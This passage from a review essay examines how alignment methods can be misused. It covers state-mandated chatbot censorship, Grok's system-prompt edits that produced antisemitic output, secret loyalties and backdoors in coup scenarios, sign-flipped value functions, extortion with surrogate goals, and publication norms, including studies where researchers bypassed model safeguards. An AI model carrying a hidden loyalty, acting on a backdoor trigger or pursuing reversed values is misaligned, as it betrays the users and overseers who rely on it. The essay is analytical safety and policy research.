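The effects are visible in finished models. Financial Times journalists watched a Chinese model, Yi-large, write an answer critical of Xi and then replace it with a refusal, which suggests a run-time filter. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* reports tests of R1-0528, which DeepSeek released in May 2025. It was the company's most strictly controlled model up to then, and it answered sensitive questions about China with the government's standard phrases.

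Ball and Hackemann also note that some Western models censor themselves when questioned in Simplified Chinese. They attribute this to the Chinese government's influence on the text available for training. This shows that censorship can spread to models whose developers never intended it, but it is weak evidence about the misuse of alignment methods, because the government censored the Chinese internet to control human readers and began long before developers trained chatbots on that text.

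### Whether censors need alignment methods

As Ball and Hackemann acknowledge, governments have other ways to censor AI. China blocks Western chatbots. According to Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025), the authorities also removed nearly a million pieces of AI-generated content in three months. A government that can ban a model might seem to gain little from alignment research.

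But a ban also deprives the country of a useful product. Semafor reports that some Chinese officials are reluctant to regulate too heavily in case the country falls behind the United States. Alignment methods make this choice easier because they let a chatbot write code and answer medical questions while avoiding subjects the Party dislikes. Alignment research therefore contributes to censorship mainly by reducing how much usefulness a country has to give up to censor a chatbot.

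Axios reports that removing politically sensitive text still slows training, and that building political controls takes staff time and computing power that companies could have spent on better models. Because generative AI is unpredictable, the Chinese government can never be completely certain that a chatbot will stay within the limits. This unreliability gives Chinese users a little protection, which better alignment would reduce. Guest and colleagues predicted this effect in general terms, and here it applies to systems already in use.

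Competition between models could also limit the damage. Ball and Hackemann recommend preserving a variety of models because, they argue, no single one can be neutral. This would help people in Berlin, who can compare several chatbots' answers, more than people in Beijing, who have far less choice and whose approved models must all follow the same rules. Preserving variety also conflicts somewhat with Guest and colleagues' remedies, which would reduce the number of people able to build or hold powerful models.

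Variety helps less if the competing models share an origin. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* warns that the political controls in exported Chinese models can survive when a foreign developer adapts them. Some companies abroad deployed a DeepSeek model without trying to remove its bias towards the Party, and others tried but did not always succeed. Their difficulty is surprising because ordinary safeguards are easy to strip from open-weight models. A likely explanation is that refusal is a simple behavior that developers add late in training, while a slanted account of history may appear throughout much of the training data.

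### Grok's instructions

A government usually has to work through companies, but a company's owner can change its model directly. Ball and Hackemann's main example is Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Musk said publicly that he would "fix" answers he disagreed with on subjects such as left-wing violence and non-binary genders, and Grok's tone soon shifted. In 2025 it also promoted claims of a white genocide in South Africa. The changes seem to have come from edits to the system prompt, which don't require retraining the model.

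Ball and Hackemann go further than one of their sources on the South African claims. They write that someone purposely realigned Grok to promote Musk's political agenda, but the headline of the New York Times article they cite attributes the behaviour to an employee's change. That supports the view that somebody at xAI redirected the model, but not that Musk ordered it.

Another edit told Grok to be more "politically incorrect". Ball and Hackemann report that changes of this kind also led it to give antisemitic answers, praise Hitler and deny the Holocaust's death toll. The research on persona features suggests a possible reason. A short instruction can call up a whole character from the training text, and people who describe themselves as politically incorrect in that text may often express other extreme opinions too. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation on Grok. Editing the system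 prompt is the easiest way to redirect a model, but if this explanation is right, it is also rather imprecise. The Chinese approach, with its thousands of test questions, takes far more work but gives the principal closer control.

Grok only partly meets Ball and Hackemann's test, which is whether private interests are served at the expense of users who cannot see or challenge the decision. Musk had announced his intentions, reporters connected the new behaviour with the system prompt, and dissatisfied users could choose another chatbot. A quieter change to a more widely used model would fit the test better.

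The law restrains some of these actors. The European Union's Digital Services Act and AI Act prohibit some kinds of manipulation and require companies to report on risks. In the United States, the constitution would probably prevent the government from ordering companies to censor their models, although the Trump administration has put pressure on them to remove instructions about diversity. Ball and Hackemann point out that the First Amendment may also protect an owner who slants his own model, because it covers private speech. Legal protection is weakest where the government is the bad principal, as in China, where the law compels companies to censor.

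### Secret loyalty

Censorship shows up in a model's answers, so people can find it by asking about the forbidden subjects. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, raise the possibility of a hidden loyalty, in which a leader or small faction trains AI systems to serve them secretly while everyone else believes the systems serve a company, an army or the state. Coups have always required many people to cooperate, and any of them might refuse or reveal the plan. If AI systems took over the work of soldiers and officials, their secret loyalty could make this cooperation unnecessary.

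As with censorship, alignment methods can make a model serve its principal without inverting the value function, but here the real principal is hidden. Better alignment would make this secret loyalty more dependable, because the model would have to work out what that principal wanted in situations nobody had prepared it for.

There is much less evidence that a model can be trained to be loyal to a particular person than that it can be trained to censor. The experiments with insecure code showed that a model can behave normally until a trigger appears and then misbehave in many ways, but lasting loyalty to one person would be much harder to produce. If one employee at xAI could change the politics of Grok, a widely used chatbot, the people officially in charge of a model may not fully control whom it serves. That change was obvious from Grok's answers, but a loyalty trained into the weights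 might not be.

The 2025 Chinese standard requires companies to inspect their models regularly for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers. A state that relies on models to follow the Party's line has a strong interest in knowing that they do not also follow instructions from someone else.

### Whether alignment research should stop

Some people might conclude that alignment research should stop, and Ball and Hackemann set out a libertarian argument for stopping it. On this view, adults should be able to get the information they ask for. People can write extremist pamphlets in Microsoft Word, and nobody expects Microsoft to check each document. The tricks that sometimes get past a model's safeguards could be seen as protection against censorship, like the virtual private networks people use to reach blocked websites. Researchers who made models impossible to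 trick would remove that protection.

Ball and Hackemann reject the conclusion. They cite reports of people driven to suicide after conversations with chatbots that were poorly aligned or not aligned at all, and they expect criminals and terrorists to benefit if safeguards disappear. They argue that alignment will matter more as AI systems act with less human supervision, because mistakes will cause harm directly. They regard secure alignment as critical for a system that could carry out many far-reaching tasks at once.

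This is a good answer to the proposal to stop all alignment research. It is less convincing against the narrower proposal to stop making refusals harder to get around. A refusal that no user can overcome is as valuable to a censor as to a developer trying to prevent people from making bioweapons, and both would use the same technique to produce it. The libertarian argument is strongest here, though following it would also leave refusals of dangerous requests easier to get around.

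Stopping alignment research would do little to help people whose governments already censor chatbots. Chinese companies have the methods, and they have a commercial reason to keep improving them because customers want chatbots that follow instructions.

### Redirection compared with inversion

There is much better evidence for redirection than for inversion. The clearest cases of inversion are an accident that OpenAI noticed within a day, a demonstration by drug researchers who made none of the molecules, and an "evil" model that somebody shared online. The evidence for redirection includes a Chinese national standard with numerical targets and tests of the models that companies built under China's rules.

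The motive for redirection is also easier to understand than the motive for inversion. Most misusers, including censors, want an obedient model, which redirection provides. An inverted model would serve them worse, which is why the inversion argument is weakest at its fifth premise.

How much harm alignment research has added in this way is less certain. The tests record what models refuse to say, but not what their users come to believe. Censors used keyword lists and blocked websites long before preference training existed, and nobody seems to have measured how much each method contributes to chatbot censorship. Researchers could compare two versions of the same model, one with political preference training and one with only keyword filters, and measure how much forbidden material each lets through and how useful each remains for ordinary questions. If the filtered version did nearly as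 well on both, alignment research would have given censors little help. The Chinese limit on unnecessary refusals suggests that the filtered version would do worse, because a keyword filter cannot easily distinguish a permitted question about the Party's history from a forbidden one.

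## Reversal in a very capable system: outcomes worse than extinction

People could switch off every reversed system described so far, but some writers worry about one too powerful to switch off. Their usual example of a system that is indifferent to people is an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system able to do most kinds of intellectual work at least as well as people) that turns everything within reach into paperclips, killing everyone quickly and without malice. A system that pursued the opposite of human values would instead have a reason to keep people alive and make them suffer. EA Forum's *Hellish existential catastrophe* defines this kind of outcome, also called a hyperexistential catastrophe, as one that destroys humanity's long-term potential and creates negative value on an astronomical scale.

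Most of the writing on this subject consists of essays and forum debates, and the probabilities in it are guesses.

### Keeping a design away from its opposite

In Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that the design of an AGI should be far from any design that would cause an outcome worse than extinction. Suppose developers wrote down V, the exact human value function, and built a system to maximise it. A system that maximises −V would differ from theirs by a single sign. Both would require the same difficult knowledge of what people care about and how to bring it about.

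V can also lead to harm through extortion. Anyone who wants something from a system that values V can threaten it with whatever V ranks lowest, and so has a reason to prepare that outcome.

Yudkowsky accepts that a powerful AGI will always be close to some disaster. A small change could make any system able to save the world destroy it instead, just as a small change could make a calculator that correctly adds 17 and 17 give −34. Engineers can only try to prevent such errors. But he thinks they can keep an AGI further from hyperexistential catastrophes, which are outcomes worse than extinction, because far fewer goals lead to them. Most simple goals, pursued without limit, would kill everyone rather than cause something worse, and only a system that singles out particular terrible outcomes would aim for them.

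One remedy he considers is a decoy. Developers add a term W, so that the system maximises

U = V + W

where W treats some meaningless event, such as a certain string of characters appearing on a piece of paper, as the worst thing that could happen. If the sign of U flips, the system fills the universe with pieces of paper, which is no worse than paperclips. An extortionist would threaten to produce the paper too.

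Yudkowsky warns that this remedy would fail. The system would infer that nobody would write the string unless its own value function mentioned it. The best way to prevent the event would then be to omit W from its successor's values, leaving only V. He suggests choosing an event that would happen at least once anyway, so that deleting W would not prevent it. W would also need a low enough weight that the system did not neglect everything else to avoid the event. But a decoy works on a reversed system only if W outweighs the worst possible outcome under V, and it is hard to see how one weight could satisfy both requirements.

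The decoy also protects only against an error that reverses all of U. If a bug reverses V alone, the system maximises −V + W, so it avoids the paper while harming people as much as it can. OpenAI's 2019 accident was probably a partial reversal of this kind, since the model stayed fluent.

Yudkowsky prefers that the first AGI do a limited task and not represent human values in full, especially the distinction between death and fates worse than death. It would avoid all side effects except those its operators had approved. If it learned from labelled examples, the labellers would give death and everything worse the same "bad" label. Reversing its values would then not direct it toward anything worse than extinction. He concludes that developers of an early AGI should not try to teach it all human values, which is the goal of much alignment research.

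He later included the principle in a list of rules for a limited AI, which he wrote as part of a work of fiction. *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag* describes the rules as the kind people would build into a system meant to do one job without destroying the world. In the version reproduced in *Corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*, another rule limits the system's values to a range from 0 to 1 and requires its ordinary work to cover most of that range. An ordinary failure would then score nearly as low as the worst catastrophe, so a reversed system would gain little by causing a catastrophe instead.

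### Getting human values almost right

Brian Tomasik's essay on near misses, on the website Reducing Suffering, covers sign errors among other topics. A near miss is an AGI whose values are close to human values but wrong in some way that matters. Unlike an AGI with no particular interest in creatures that can suffer, a near miss might create enormous numbers of them, so any mistake about how they should live would be repeated on the same scale.

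Tomasik's simplest example, SignFlip, is Yudkowsky's system that maximises −V. Error-correcting memory would prevent a stray cosmic ray from flipping the sign. Tomasik worries more about human error, and mentions college physics problems he got right except for a minus sign. In a real case from the 2016 American presidential election, an aide to Hillary Clinton's campaign, asked about a suspicious email, called it "legitimate" and advised changing the password immediately. The reply did harm that gibberish would not have done, and the aide later said he had meant to type "illegitimate".

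The other example, MisconfiguredMinds, has no sign error. People ask an AGI to fill the universe with happy creatures, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so it creates minds with severe depression or anxiety. The suffering would be much less intense than in SignFlip, because nothing is optimising for it, but the number of sufferers could be astronomical.

Tomasik then considers how the risk of a near miss depends on the amount of alignment research. Without any research, near misses almost never happen because AGI is not aimed at human values. With perfect research, they never happen. The risk peaks somewhere in between, so further research raises it before the peak and lowers it afterward.

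Tomasik points out that the curve leaves out every other source of suffering, and he is unsure whether near misses are worse overall. A near miss might at least avoid causing the most extreme agony, while a paperclip maker would simulate creatures in pain if that helped it make paperclips. He would rather fund research on avoiding near misses than change the total amount of alignment research.

A single curve may also be too simple. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that alignment has more than one dimension and that slightly human-like preferences mostly do not lead to a slightly nice future. If so, the outcome would depend more on the kind of mistake made than on the amount of research done. Two systems could be equally close to human values by some overall measure, yet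 one might fill the universe with suffering and the other might leave it without people.

### When the values are the danger

In *The case against AI alignment*, Andrew Sauer accepts that an unaligned AGI would probably kill everyone, but thinks an aligned one would be worse. He argues that almost everyone has some group they would like to see suffer or whose suffering does not trouble them. Many people have sincerely told someone to burn in hell. An AGI aligned with whoever controls it would carry out such wishes, and he doubts that more knowledge and reflection would remove them.

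Technology would also remove the natural limits on cruelty. Today a victim eventually dies, but a mind copied into a computer would not have to. The controller's values could be fixed permanently. An AI that maximizes paperclips, by contrast, would only kill people who would have died within a century anyway, so Sauer opposes any measure that makes a powerful AI more likely to share human values.

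Readers replied that extreme torture is rare and that only a very small percentage of ordinary people have ever become sadists. This weakens the claim about hatred but not the one about indifference. Another commenter pointed out that a person's considered values might include a meat industry with real animals, which an aligned AGI would then provide. In *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, jonleighton and david-veldran (2026) develop this milder worry, arguing that aligning powerful AI with society's present values could preserve society's moral blind spots and even make them permanent. Unlike Sauer's argument, theirs doesn't need to assume that anybody wants others to suffer.

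Sauer's preference for the paperclip maker depends on two further claims. The first is that an indifferent AGI would cause little suffering. Sauer doubts that processes capable of suffering would be useful to it, since they would tend to work against the system running them, but Tomasik takes the possibility more seriously. The second is the moral claim that extreme suffering is worse than extinction. One reader denied this, and anyone who agrees with that reader can accept Sauer's view of human nature and still reject his conclusion.

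### Three arguments with different premises

The Foundational Research Institute's *Suffering focused AI safety* (2016) distinguishes controlled AI gone bad, near misses and uncontrolled AI. Sauer fears controlled AI gone bad, where the engineering succeeds but the people in charge are at fault. Most of Tomasik's near misses require a small engineering failure. Yudkowsky's case requires an unusual combination, in which developers succeed at the hardest part, representing V, and then either make an elementary mistake or leave the system open to threats.

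The remedies therefore differ. Checking the code for sign errors helps against SignFlip but not against MisconfiguredMinds, where every sign is correct. A more accurate account of human values would prevent MisconfiguredMinds but make a sign flip worse. Sauer would object to both improvements because they make it easier for the wrong people to get what they want. His argument concerns alignment that is redirected, or that even works exactly as its makers intended, without any inversion.

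### Whether anyone would notice

*Accurate Models of AI Risk Are Hyperexistential Exfohazards* argues that nobody is likely to build a hell by accident, because describing a perfect world to a machine takes a great deal of information and describing its opposite takes about as much. Developers who cannot specify a good world cannot specify a hell either, so their failures would kill everyone instead. Like Sauer, the essay warns about what people would deliberately choose, but it rejects the conclusion that humanity should give up.

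This is a good argument that a system is unlikely to arrive at −V by chance. It is much weaker once somebody has specified V, because −V then takes only one more bit of information, the sign. Yudkowsky's principle is meant to prevent that situation. The argument also does not cover MisconfiguredMinds, which does not require a system that aims at suffering.

The main reassurance in *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, a forum discussion prompted by OpenAI's accident, is that a sign error is obvious. A system trained from scratch on a reversed objective would behave badly long before it learned to hide this, and people would turn it off. Often it would fail to learn anything at all. One participant put the chance that such a system would kill everyone before anyone noticed at less than one in a million. The person who started the discussion first put the chance of a catastrophe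 of this kind at roughly one in 3,000, then lowered that estimate by a factor of ten. Another participant kept their estimate near one in a million, rather than lower, because a sign error had already happened at a major AI company.

The participant who gave the lowest figure thought the bug would be more plausible if developers first built a capable system and then inserted a goal, but seriously doubted that AGI would be built that way. Today's language models are closer to that case than the discussion assumed, because they get most of their values late in training. The resemblance is only partial, since developers don't insert a finished formula that the model follows literally. But a reversed model would already have knowledge when it got its values, so the argument that the bug would be obvious depends more on people watching the training and being able to stop it, and at OpenAI in 2019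 the run finished while the researchers were asleep.

An error after deployment is harder to rule out. Some systems keep learning from feedback while people use them. If a programmer changed a database so that "approved" meant "rejected", and one program still used the old meaning, the system would start learning to do what people disliked. Tests before release could not catch this, because the fault would not yet exist. Error-correcting memory would not help either, because the database would be storing what the programmer had entered. Independent checks on the feedback and a limit on how fast the system can change would help more.

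### How far down the scale goes

The consequences of a reversal also depend on what the value function ranks last. Suppose only three futures are possible: happiness without suffering, an empty universe, and suffering without happiness.

| What the value function counts | Happy future | Empty universe | Suffering future | Lowest-ranked future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness minus suffering | 1 | 0 | −1 | Suffering |
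| Suffering only | 0 | 0 | −1 | Suffering |
| Happiness only | 1 | 0 | 0 | Empty and suffering tie |
| One "bad" label for death and worse | 1 | 0 | 0 | Empty and suffering tie |

A reversed system pursues the outcome in the last column. With either of the first two functions, it tries to create suffering. With the others, it has no reason to prefer suffering to emptiness, and emptiness is probably easier to bring about. Tomasik jokes that this may be the only good argument for caring about happiness alone. He also notes that the ranking changes for MisconfiguredMinds. A system that cared only about preventing suffering would be the safest choice there, because it would not create vast numbers of minds. After a sign flip, it would be among the worst.

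He gives a calculation for people who want to reduce suffering. Let the greatest possible amount of suffering be 1, and suppose the future will contain s by default. If an AGI opposed to suffering removes all of it when it works, but creates the maximum with probability q because the sign of its value function has flipped, the expected amount is q. Giving the AGI this concern therefore increases expected suffering whenever q is greater than s. Tomasik's illustrative value for s is one in a million, and the forum's guesses for q include some above that and some below. Tomasik does not conclude that concern for suffering is harmful overall, and both q and s are too uncertain to tell which is greater.

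The ties in the table matter when a system has to choose between two very bad outcomes. A reader of Arbital objected that a system with Yudkowsky's single label would have no reason to choose extinction over something worse. Another reader doubted that anything could learn what people value without learning equally well what they disvalue, since values are largely comparisons.

The second objection seems too strong, because the current reward models that Christian and colleagues tested gave most tokens similar low scores. Preference training can thus leave the bottom of a scale vague without anyone planning it. But the system as a whole still has information about terrible outcomes, because a language model is trained on text about torture and despair before its values are trained. The strongest version of Yudkowsky's remedy, a system without the information needed to identify fates worse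 than death, would therefore require a very different way of building AI.

### What it means to negate an agent's values

All this assumes that negating a set of values has a clear meaning. Richard Ngo, a researcher who writes about AI alignment, has posed a puzzle that casts doubt on this assumption. Suppose an agent wants people with values like its own to thrive and people with different values to suffer. If somebody negates the agent's values, it is unclear who it would then want to suffer.

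Let s be +1 for people whose values match the agent's and −1 for people with the opposite values. The agent originally maximises the total of s × welfare, and after the reversal it maximises the total of −s × welfare. If "the agent's values" still means its old values, the people who shared them suffer. If it means the new, reversed values, every s also changes sign, so the two minus signs cancel and the same people thrive as before.

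Ngo also thinks some apparent values might survive a reversal. For example, a very coherent agent might take revenge because a reputation for it deters attacks. Deterrence is useful whatever the agent ultimately wants, so the agent would still have this reason for revenge after the sign of its goals changed.

The puzzle barely weakens Yudkowsky's argument if V ranks states of the world without regard to the system pursuing V. It matters more for a system trained to defer to its principal. Reversing "do what my principal asks" might give a system that does the opposite of each request, and a principal who realised this could get good behaviour by asking for bad. This would not work on a system that pursued the opposite of what its principal really wanted. Which of these systems a sign error would produce depends on how the system had learned to represent deference.

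### Reversal as a threat

Hardly anyone would want to live under a reversed AGI, but someone might threaten to create one. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives an example of how threats work. Alice and Bob have $10,000 each. Alice threatens to destroy all of Bob's money, which would cost her $500, unless he pays her $1,000. If Bob cares only about his expected amount of money, he should pay when he thinks she is more than 10% likely to carry out the threat.

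Alice has a problem too, because carrying out the threat after he refuses only costs her money. If she commits herself to doing it anyway, the threat is worth making when the chance that Bob pays is greater than

cost ÷ (cost + demand) = 500 ÷ 1,500

or one third. Someone who threatened to release a reversed AGI would be risking their own life and everything they cared about. With a cost that large, the fraction approaches 1, so the threat makes sense only if the victim is almost certain to give in. A person who did not mind dying, or who wrongly believed they could control the system, might still make it.

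Threats between AI systems seem more plausible, because the threatener could limit the damage to what its victim cares about. Yudkowsky warned of this kind of extortion, which doesn't require anyone to reverse the victim's values. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* proposes a decoy much like W, called a surrogate goal. An AI system would come to care strongly about preventing, for instance, the creation of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. An extortionist would then threaten to make the sphere rather than to hurt people. The system might still give up resources, but carrying out the threat would do no real harm.

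According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed using surrogate goals as decoys for threats in unpublished work in 2016, and Yudkowsky reached a similar idea independently. Baumann agrees with Yudkowsky that a system might want to delete its surrogate goal, but thinks developers could prevent this by making the system value keeping its present goals. He admits it is unclear how to do this without also blocking useful changes. For a surrogate goal to work, extortionists must also believe it is genuine and find threatening it about as attractive as threatening the original goal. If it is less attractive, they will go back to threatening people.

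Baumann also quotes Stuart Armstrong's proposal for a value function that would be safe both to maximise and to minimise. It assigns 1 to one excellent future, −1 to another, and 0 to everything else. Either sign then leads to an excellent future, under certain assumptions about which futures the system can bring about. However, the function gives mediocre and terrible futures the same value, so it offers no protection if both excellent futures are out of reach.

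### What present systems can test

No existing model contains anything close to V. Neither the reversed GPT-2 nor the models trained on insecure code consistently pursued the worst outcome they could identify. Confirming the Waluigi effect would show only that a bad character is easy to reach, not that a model would maximise −V. Studying present models also cannot settle how much suffering an indifferent AGI would cause, or whether a mind in a computer can suffer.

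Researchers can test some of the remedies. They could train one reward model on detailed rankings of bad answers and another on a single "bad" label, then reverse each and compare the results, using harmless stand-ins for bad behaviour. They could also introduce sign errors into training runs without telling the staff, and measure how long the errors last.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) proposes methods for making language-model agents respond to a threat against the surrogate goal as they would to a threat against the original goal. Bargaining experiments can test whether an agent does this reliably, but not whether a system able to redesign itself would keep the surrogate goal, which was Yudkowsky's objection.

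A more radical alternative is to give an AGI no values of its own. Max Harms, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a system that defers entirely to its human operators and does not mind being modified or shut down, according to Wilbin's introduction to an interview with him. Such a system would contain no V to reverse, but it would also serve a cruel operator, which is what Sauer fears. Harms says no AI company is working on his proposal.

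## How machine learning came to worry about its own publications

Nearly all the alignment methods that the inversion argument concerns are public. Machine learning researchers usually post their papers online, often with code, and for a long time few asked whether someone might misuse the results. That began to change around 2018. Since then, companies have withheld models, datasets and code for fear of misuse, but they have seldom withheld a method for giving a model its values.

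### Earlier sciences and the 2018 report

In 1939, before the Second World War began, the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues not to publish results on nuclear fission, so that Germany could not use them to build a bomb. A group in Paris published anyway, and American physicists did not organise a system for withholding such papers until 1940. Biologists had a similar dispute in late 2011, when an American advisory board asked two journals to leave out details of experiments that had made bird flu spread between ferrets. The board changed its mind in 2012 after reading revised versions, and the journals published both papers.

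Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, brought the subject to AI. The report had 26 authors from universities, OpenAI, and civil liberties and security organisations, and grew out of a workshop in Oxford the year before. They distinguished the use of AI to hurt others, which was their topic, from AI safety, which they described as dealing with unintended harm. Inversion fits neither category well, because it is something a malicious person might do with the products of safety research.

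The report asked AI researchers to let the risk of misuse influence what they worked on, and to warn the people concerned when a harmful application was foreseeable. It also raised the possibility of delaying or withholding some papers. Researchers might assess the risks before publishing in especially sensitive areas, or share certain results only with organisations that met security and ethical standards. A third option was central access, in which customers would use an AI system as a service without getting its technical details.

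Brundage and colleagues offered these as ideas to study and stressed the benefits of open research. They admired how biologists had debated gain-of-function research, which makes organisms more dangerous in order to understand a threat. They also warned companies not to cite the risk of misuse as an excuse for secrecy that served their competitive position. At the time, AI laboratories that withheld results usually did so to protect intellectual property.

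### The staged release of GPT-2

Miles Brundage, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the report, were soon involved in the first big test of these ideas. In February 2019 they and four colleagues announced GPT-2 in OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications*. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and had learned to predict text from 8 million web pages. It could continue almost any opening with a page or more of fairly coherent prose, although it sometimes made mistakes such as describing fires burning under water.

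OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others, fill social media with abusive or fake posts, and produce spam. It therefore published a paper and a much smaller model, but withheld the full model, the training code and the dataset. OpenAI called this an experiment and admitted it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that some researchers could already reproduce the work, but expected a delay to limit how many did so at first and give everyone else time to discuss the consequences.

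The company then released larger versions in steps. In May it published a model about a quarter of the full size and gave the two largest to selected partners in AI and security. It published a model about half the full size in August and the full model in November.

By then, researchers at Cornell had asked people to rate the credibility of text from different versions of GPT-2. The full model's text scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the August model and 6.07 for the May one. The full model therefore seemed to add little credibility, which made OpenAI more willing to release it. An extremism research centre at the Middlebury Institute had shown that GPT-2 could be trained further to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. Outside such tests, OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had noticed some discussion of using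 GPT-2 for spam, but no working tools or actual cases.

The lack of misuse is weak evidence about whether the delay was worthwhile. Until November, the public had only the smaller models and whatever copies others had made, so withholding the full model may have worked, or there may have been little to fear. OpenAI also acknowledged that it could not know about every threat.

Along with the full model, OpenAI released a detector that identified about 95% of the model's output. The company acknowledged that the detector could also help people avoid detection, but published it to support detection research. Similarly, a reward model could help someone who wanted the outputs it ranks last.

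### What the critics said

According to *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), a post on the site of the teaching and research group fast.ai, academics in language processing reacted mostly negatively to OpenAI's February announcement. The post set out the case for release, though its author did not claim to know the right answer.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigns for civil liberties online, objected mainly to how OpenAI had handled the release of its model. The company had let a few journalists try the full model but not outside researchers, and headlines about a robot apocalypse followed. It had published a bulleted list of dangers instead of a proper risk assessment, so nobody else could check how serious the dangers were.

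EFF also rejected OpenAI's description of its decision as responsible disclosure. In computer security, the term means privately telling a software maker about a flaw, waiting for a fix, and then publishing. Nobody could fix society's vulnerability to believable fake text, and OpenAI had set no date for publication. EFF thought the company should at least give academics the full model. The partnerships OpenAI announced in May partly did this.

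In *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (The Gradient, 2019), Hugh Zhang argued that secrecy suits only some technologies. Knowing about nuclear weapons doesn't protect anyone from fallout, so governments have to restrict uranium. But a technology that works by deception loses much of its power once people know about it. Stalin could erase his enemies from photographs because few people realised that photographs could be altered, whereas almost everybody now knows about Photoshop. Zhang thought GPT-2 was of the second kind, though he would have accepted a short delay in its release with a fixed end date.

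On this view, the main response to a reversed chatbot that writes lies would be publicity, while the response to a drug generator that proposes poisons, like the one in the 2022 toxicity study, would be restriction. The argument is less reassuring when fakes are plentiful. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply defending the company, pointed out that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so much on social media.

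OpenAI recorded that Hugging Face had decided not to release a large conversational model based on GPT-2. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built Grover to write fake news so that they could study how to detect it. They published code but at first gave the largest version only to researchers who asked for it (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020, *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*).

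Richard Socher, the chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticised OpenAI, arguing that language models were not dangerous. When his own team published one, he said that they did carry dangers and argued for more openness so that researchers would have the tools to guard against misuse. Two master's students at Brown University copied GPT-2 and published their version to show that withholding it was futile.

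Shevlane and Dafoe noticed that both sides had borrowed their arguments from computer security, where publishing a flaw usually leads to a repair within weeks. They doubted that AI research works the same way. The students had at least shown that OpenAI could not control the timing of release by itself. Szilard had the same problem with the physicists in Paris.

### Asking researchers to write about harm

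In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, required every submitted paper to include a statement of its broader impact. According to *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021), the statement didn't count towards the page limit, and reviewers could flag worrying papers for ethics specialists to examine.

NeurIPS replaced the compulsory impact statement with a checklist in 2021, but the idea spread to other conferences. *Atomist or Holist?* (2022) reports that CVPR, the leading computer vision conference, adapted the NeurIPS guidelines and "strongly encourages" authors to discuss the consequences of their work in concrete terms. The ICML 2026 call for papers allows eight pages for the main text and unlimited pages for the impact statement.

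It is less clear that these statements lead researchers to address the harms they describe. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) analysed the NeurIPS statements of 2020. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) concludes from that work that a norm alone is not enough to get harms addressed, and its own findings suggest the same.

Happe and Cito reviewed 54 papers whose authors had built AI agents that break into computer systems on their own, usually in a test environment. Anyone who obtains such an agent could use it against a system whose owner has not agreed to a test. The authors acknowledged this dual use in 31 of the papers (57%). Only 8 papers (15%) reported a concrete countermeasure, such as restricting access to the agent or advising defenders how to recognise an attack by a language model.

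The researchers took much more care to prevent accidents in their own laboratories, and 91% of the papers described such precautions. In 17% of the papers, the researchers bypassed a language model's safeguards, and none of these papers mentioned telling the model's developer.

Authors who acknowledged dual use were more likely to give defenders some general advice. They also reported concrete countermeasures more often (in 23% of papers, compared with 4%), but with so few papers this difference could be due to chance. Nearly half of those who acknowledged dual use described no countermeasure at all. Authors who released their code or prompts acknowledged dual use more often than those who released neither (in 70% of 27 papers, compared with 44% of 27).

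The review covers only what researchers wrote, and some may have taken precautions they did not mention, so Happe and Cito also made the most generous count they could. They counted general security advice and unexplained withholding of code as countermeasures, and assumed that anyone who protected a laboratory had also recognised the danger to the public. On that count, 52 of the 54 papers showed recognition and 38 had a countermeasure, which leaves a much smaller gap.

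Six leading computer security conferences have written ethics requirements into their 2026 rules, and all six reserve the right to reject papers that ignore them. USENIX Security requires authors to list what they have done to reduce possible harms or to say which harms remain, while some of the others devote only a sentence or two to ethics. Most of the 54 papers predate these rules, and only 37% of them had the separate ethics section that two of the conferences now require.

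Happe and Cito suspect that the rules will not solve the problem, because researchers can satisfy most of them by describing who might be harmed. They would prefer conferences to ask researchers what concrete steps prevent the harm and how much harm they would accept.

### Access without release

OpenAI used the 2018 report's central access model for GPT-3, its next large language model. According to Tech Policy Press, customers typed a prompt on a website and paid between a tenth of a cent and seven cents for about a thousand words. Only OpenAI and Microsoft could inspect the model's 175 billion parameters.

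A developer that keeps a model's weights private can monitor how people use the model and cut off anyone who misuses it, but it loses both abilities once people have downloaded the weights. Keeping the weights private is also a fairly good defence against inversion, since customers see only the model's answers.

But the same arrangement earns money and protects trade secrets, and outsiders can't easily tell which motive led to the decision. Brundage and colleagues had therefore asked organisations to explain their reasons publicly if they became less open.

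By 2026, companies were also restricting particular abilities within a model. In September, OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated "Critical" for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI built the public version to refuse advanced cybersecurity requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full capability.

Screening lets the company sell a powerful model without giving every customer its most dangerous skill, but the company must then decide who deserves access. Happe and Cito favour screening by developers, though they point out that it raises questions of fairness and policing, because some people get cybersecurity tools and others do not. Their finding about safeguards is also a reason not to rely on refusals alone.

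### When alignment work came under suspicion

The decisions about GPT-2, GPT-3 and Astra concerned what a model could do. In 2022 and 2023, people on online alignment research forums began to argue that alignment research might be dangerous too. Critics of RLHF complained of spillover, because the technique had made chatbots easier to sell. Others argued more generally that being able to steer a powerful system is itself a powerful capability.

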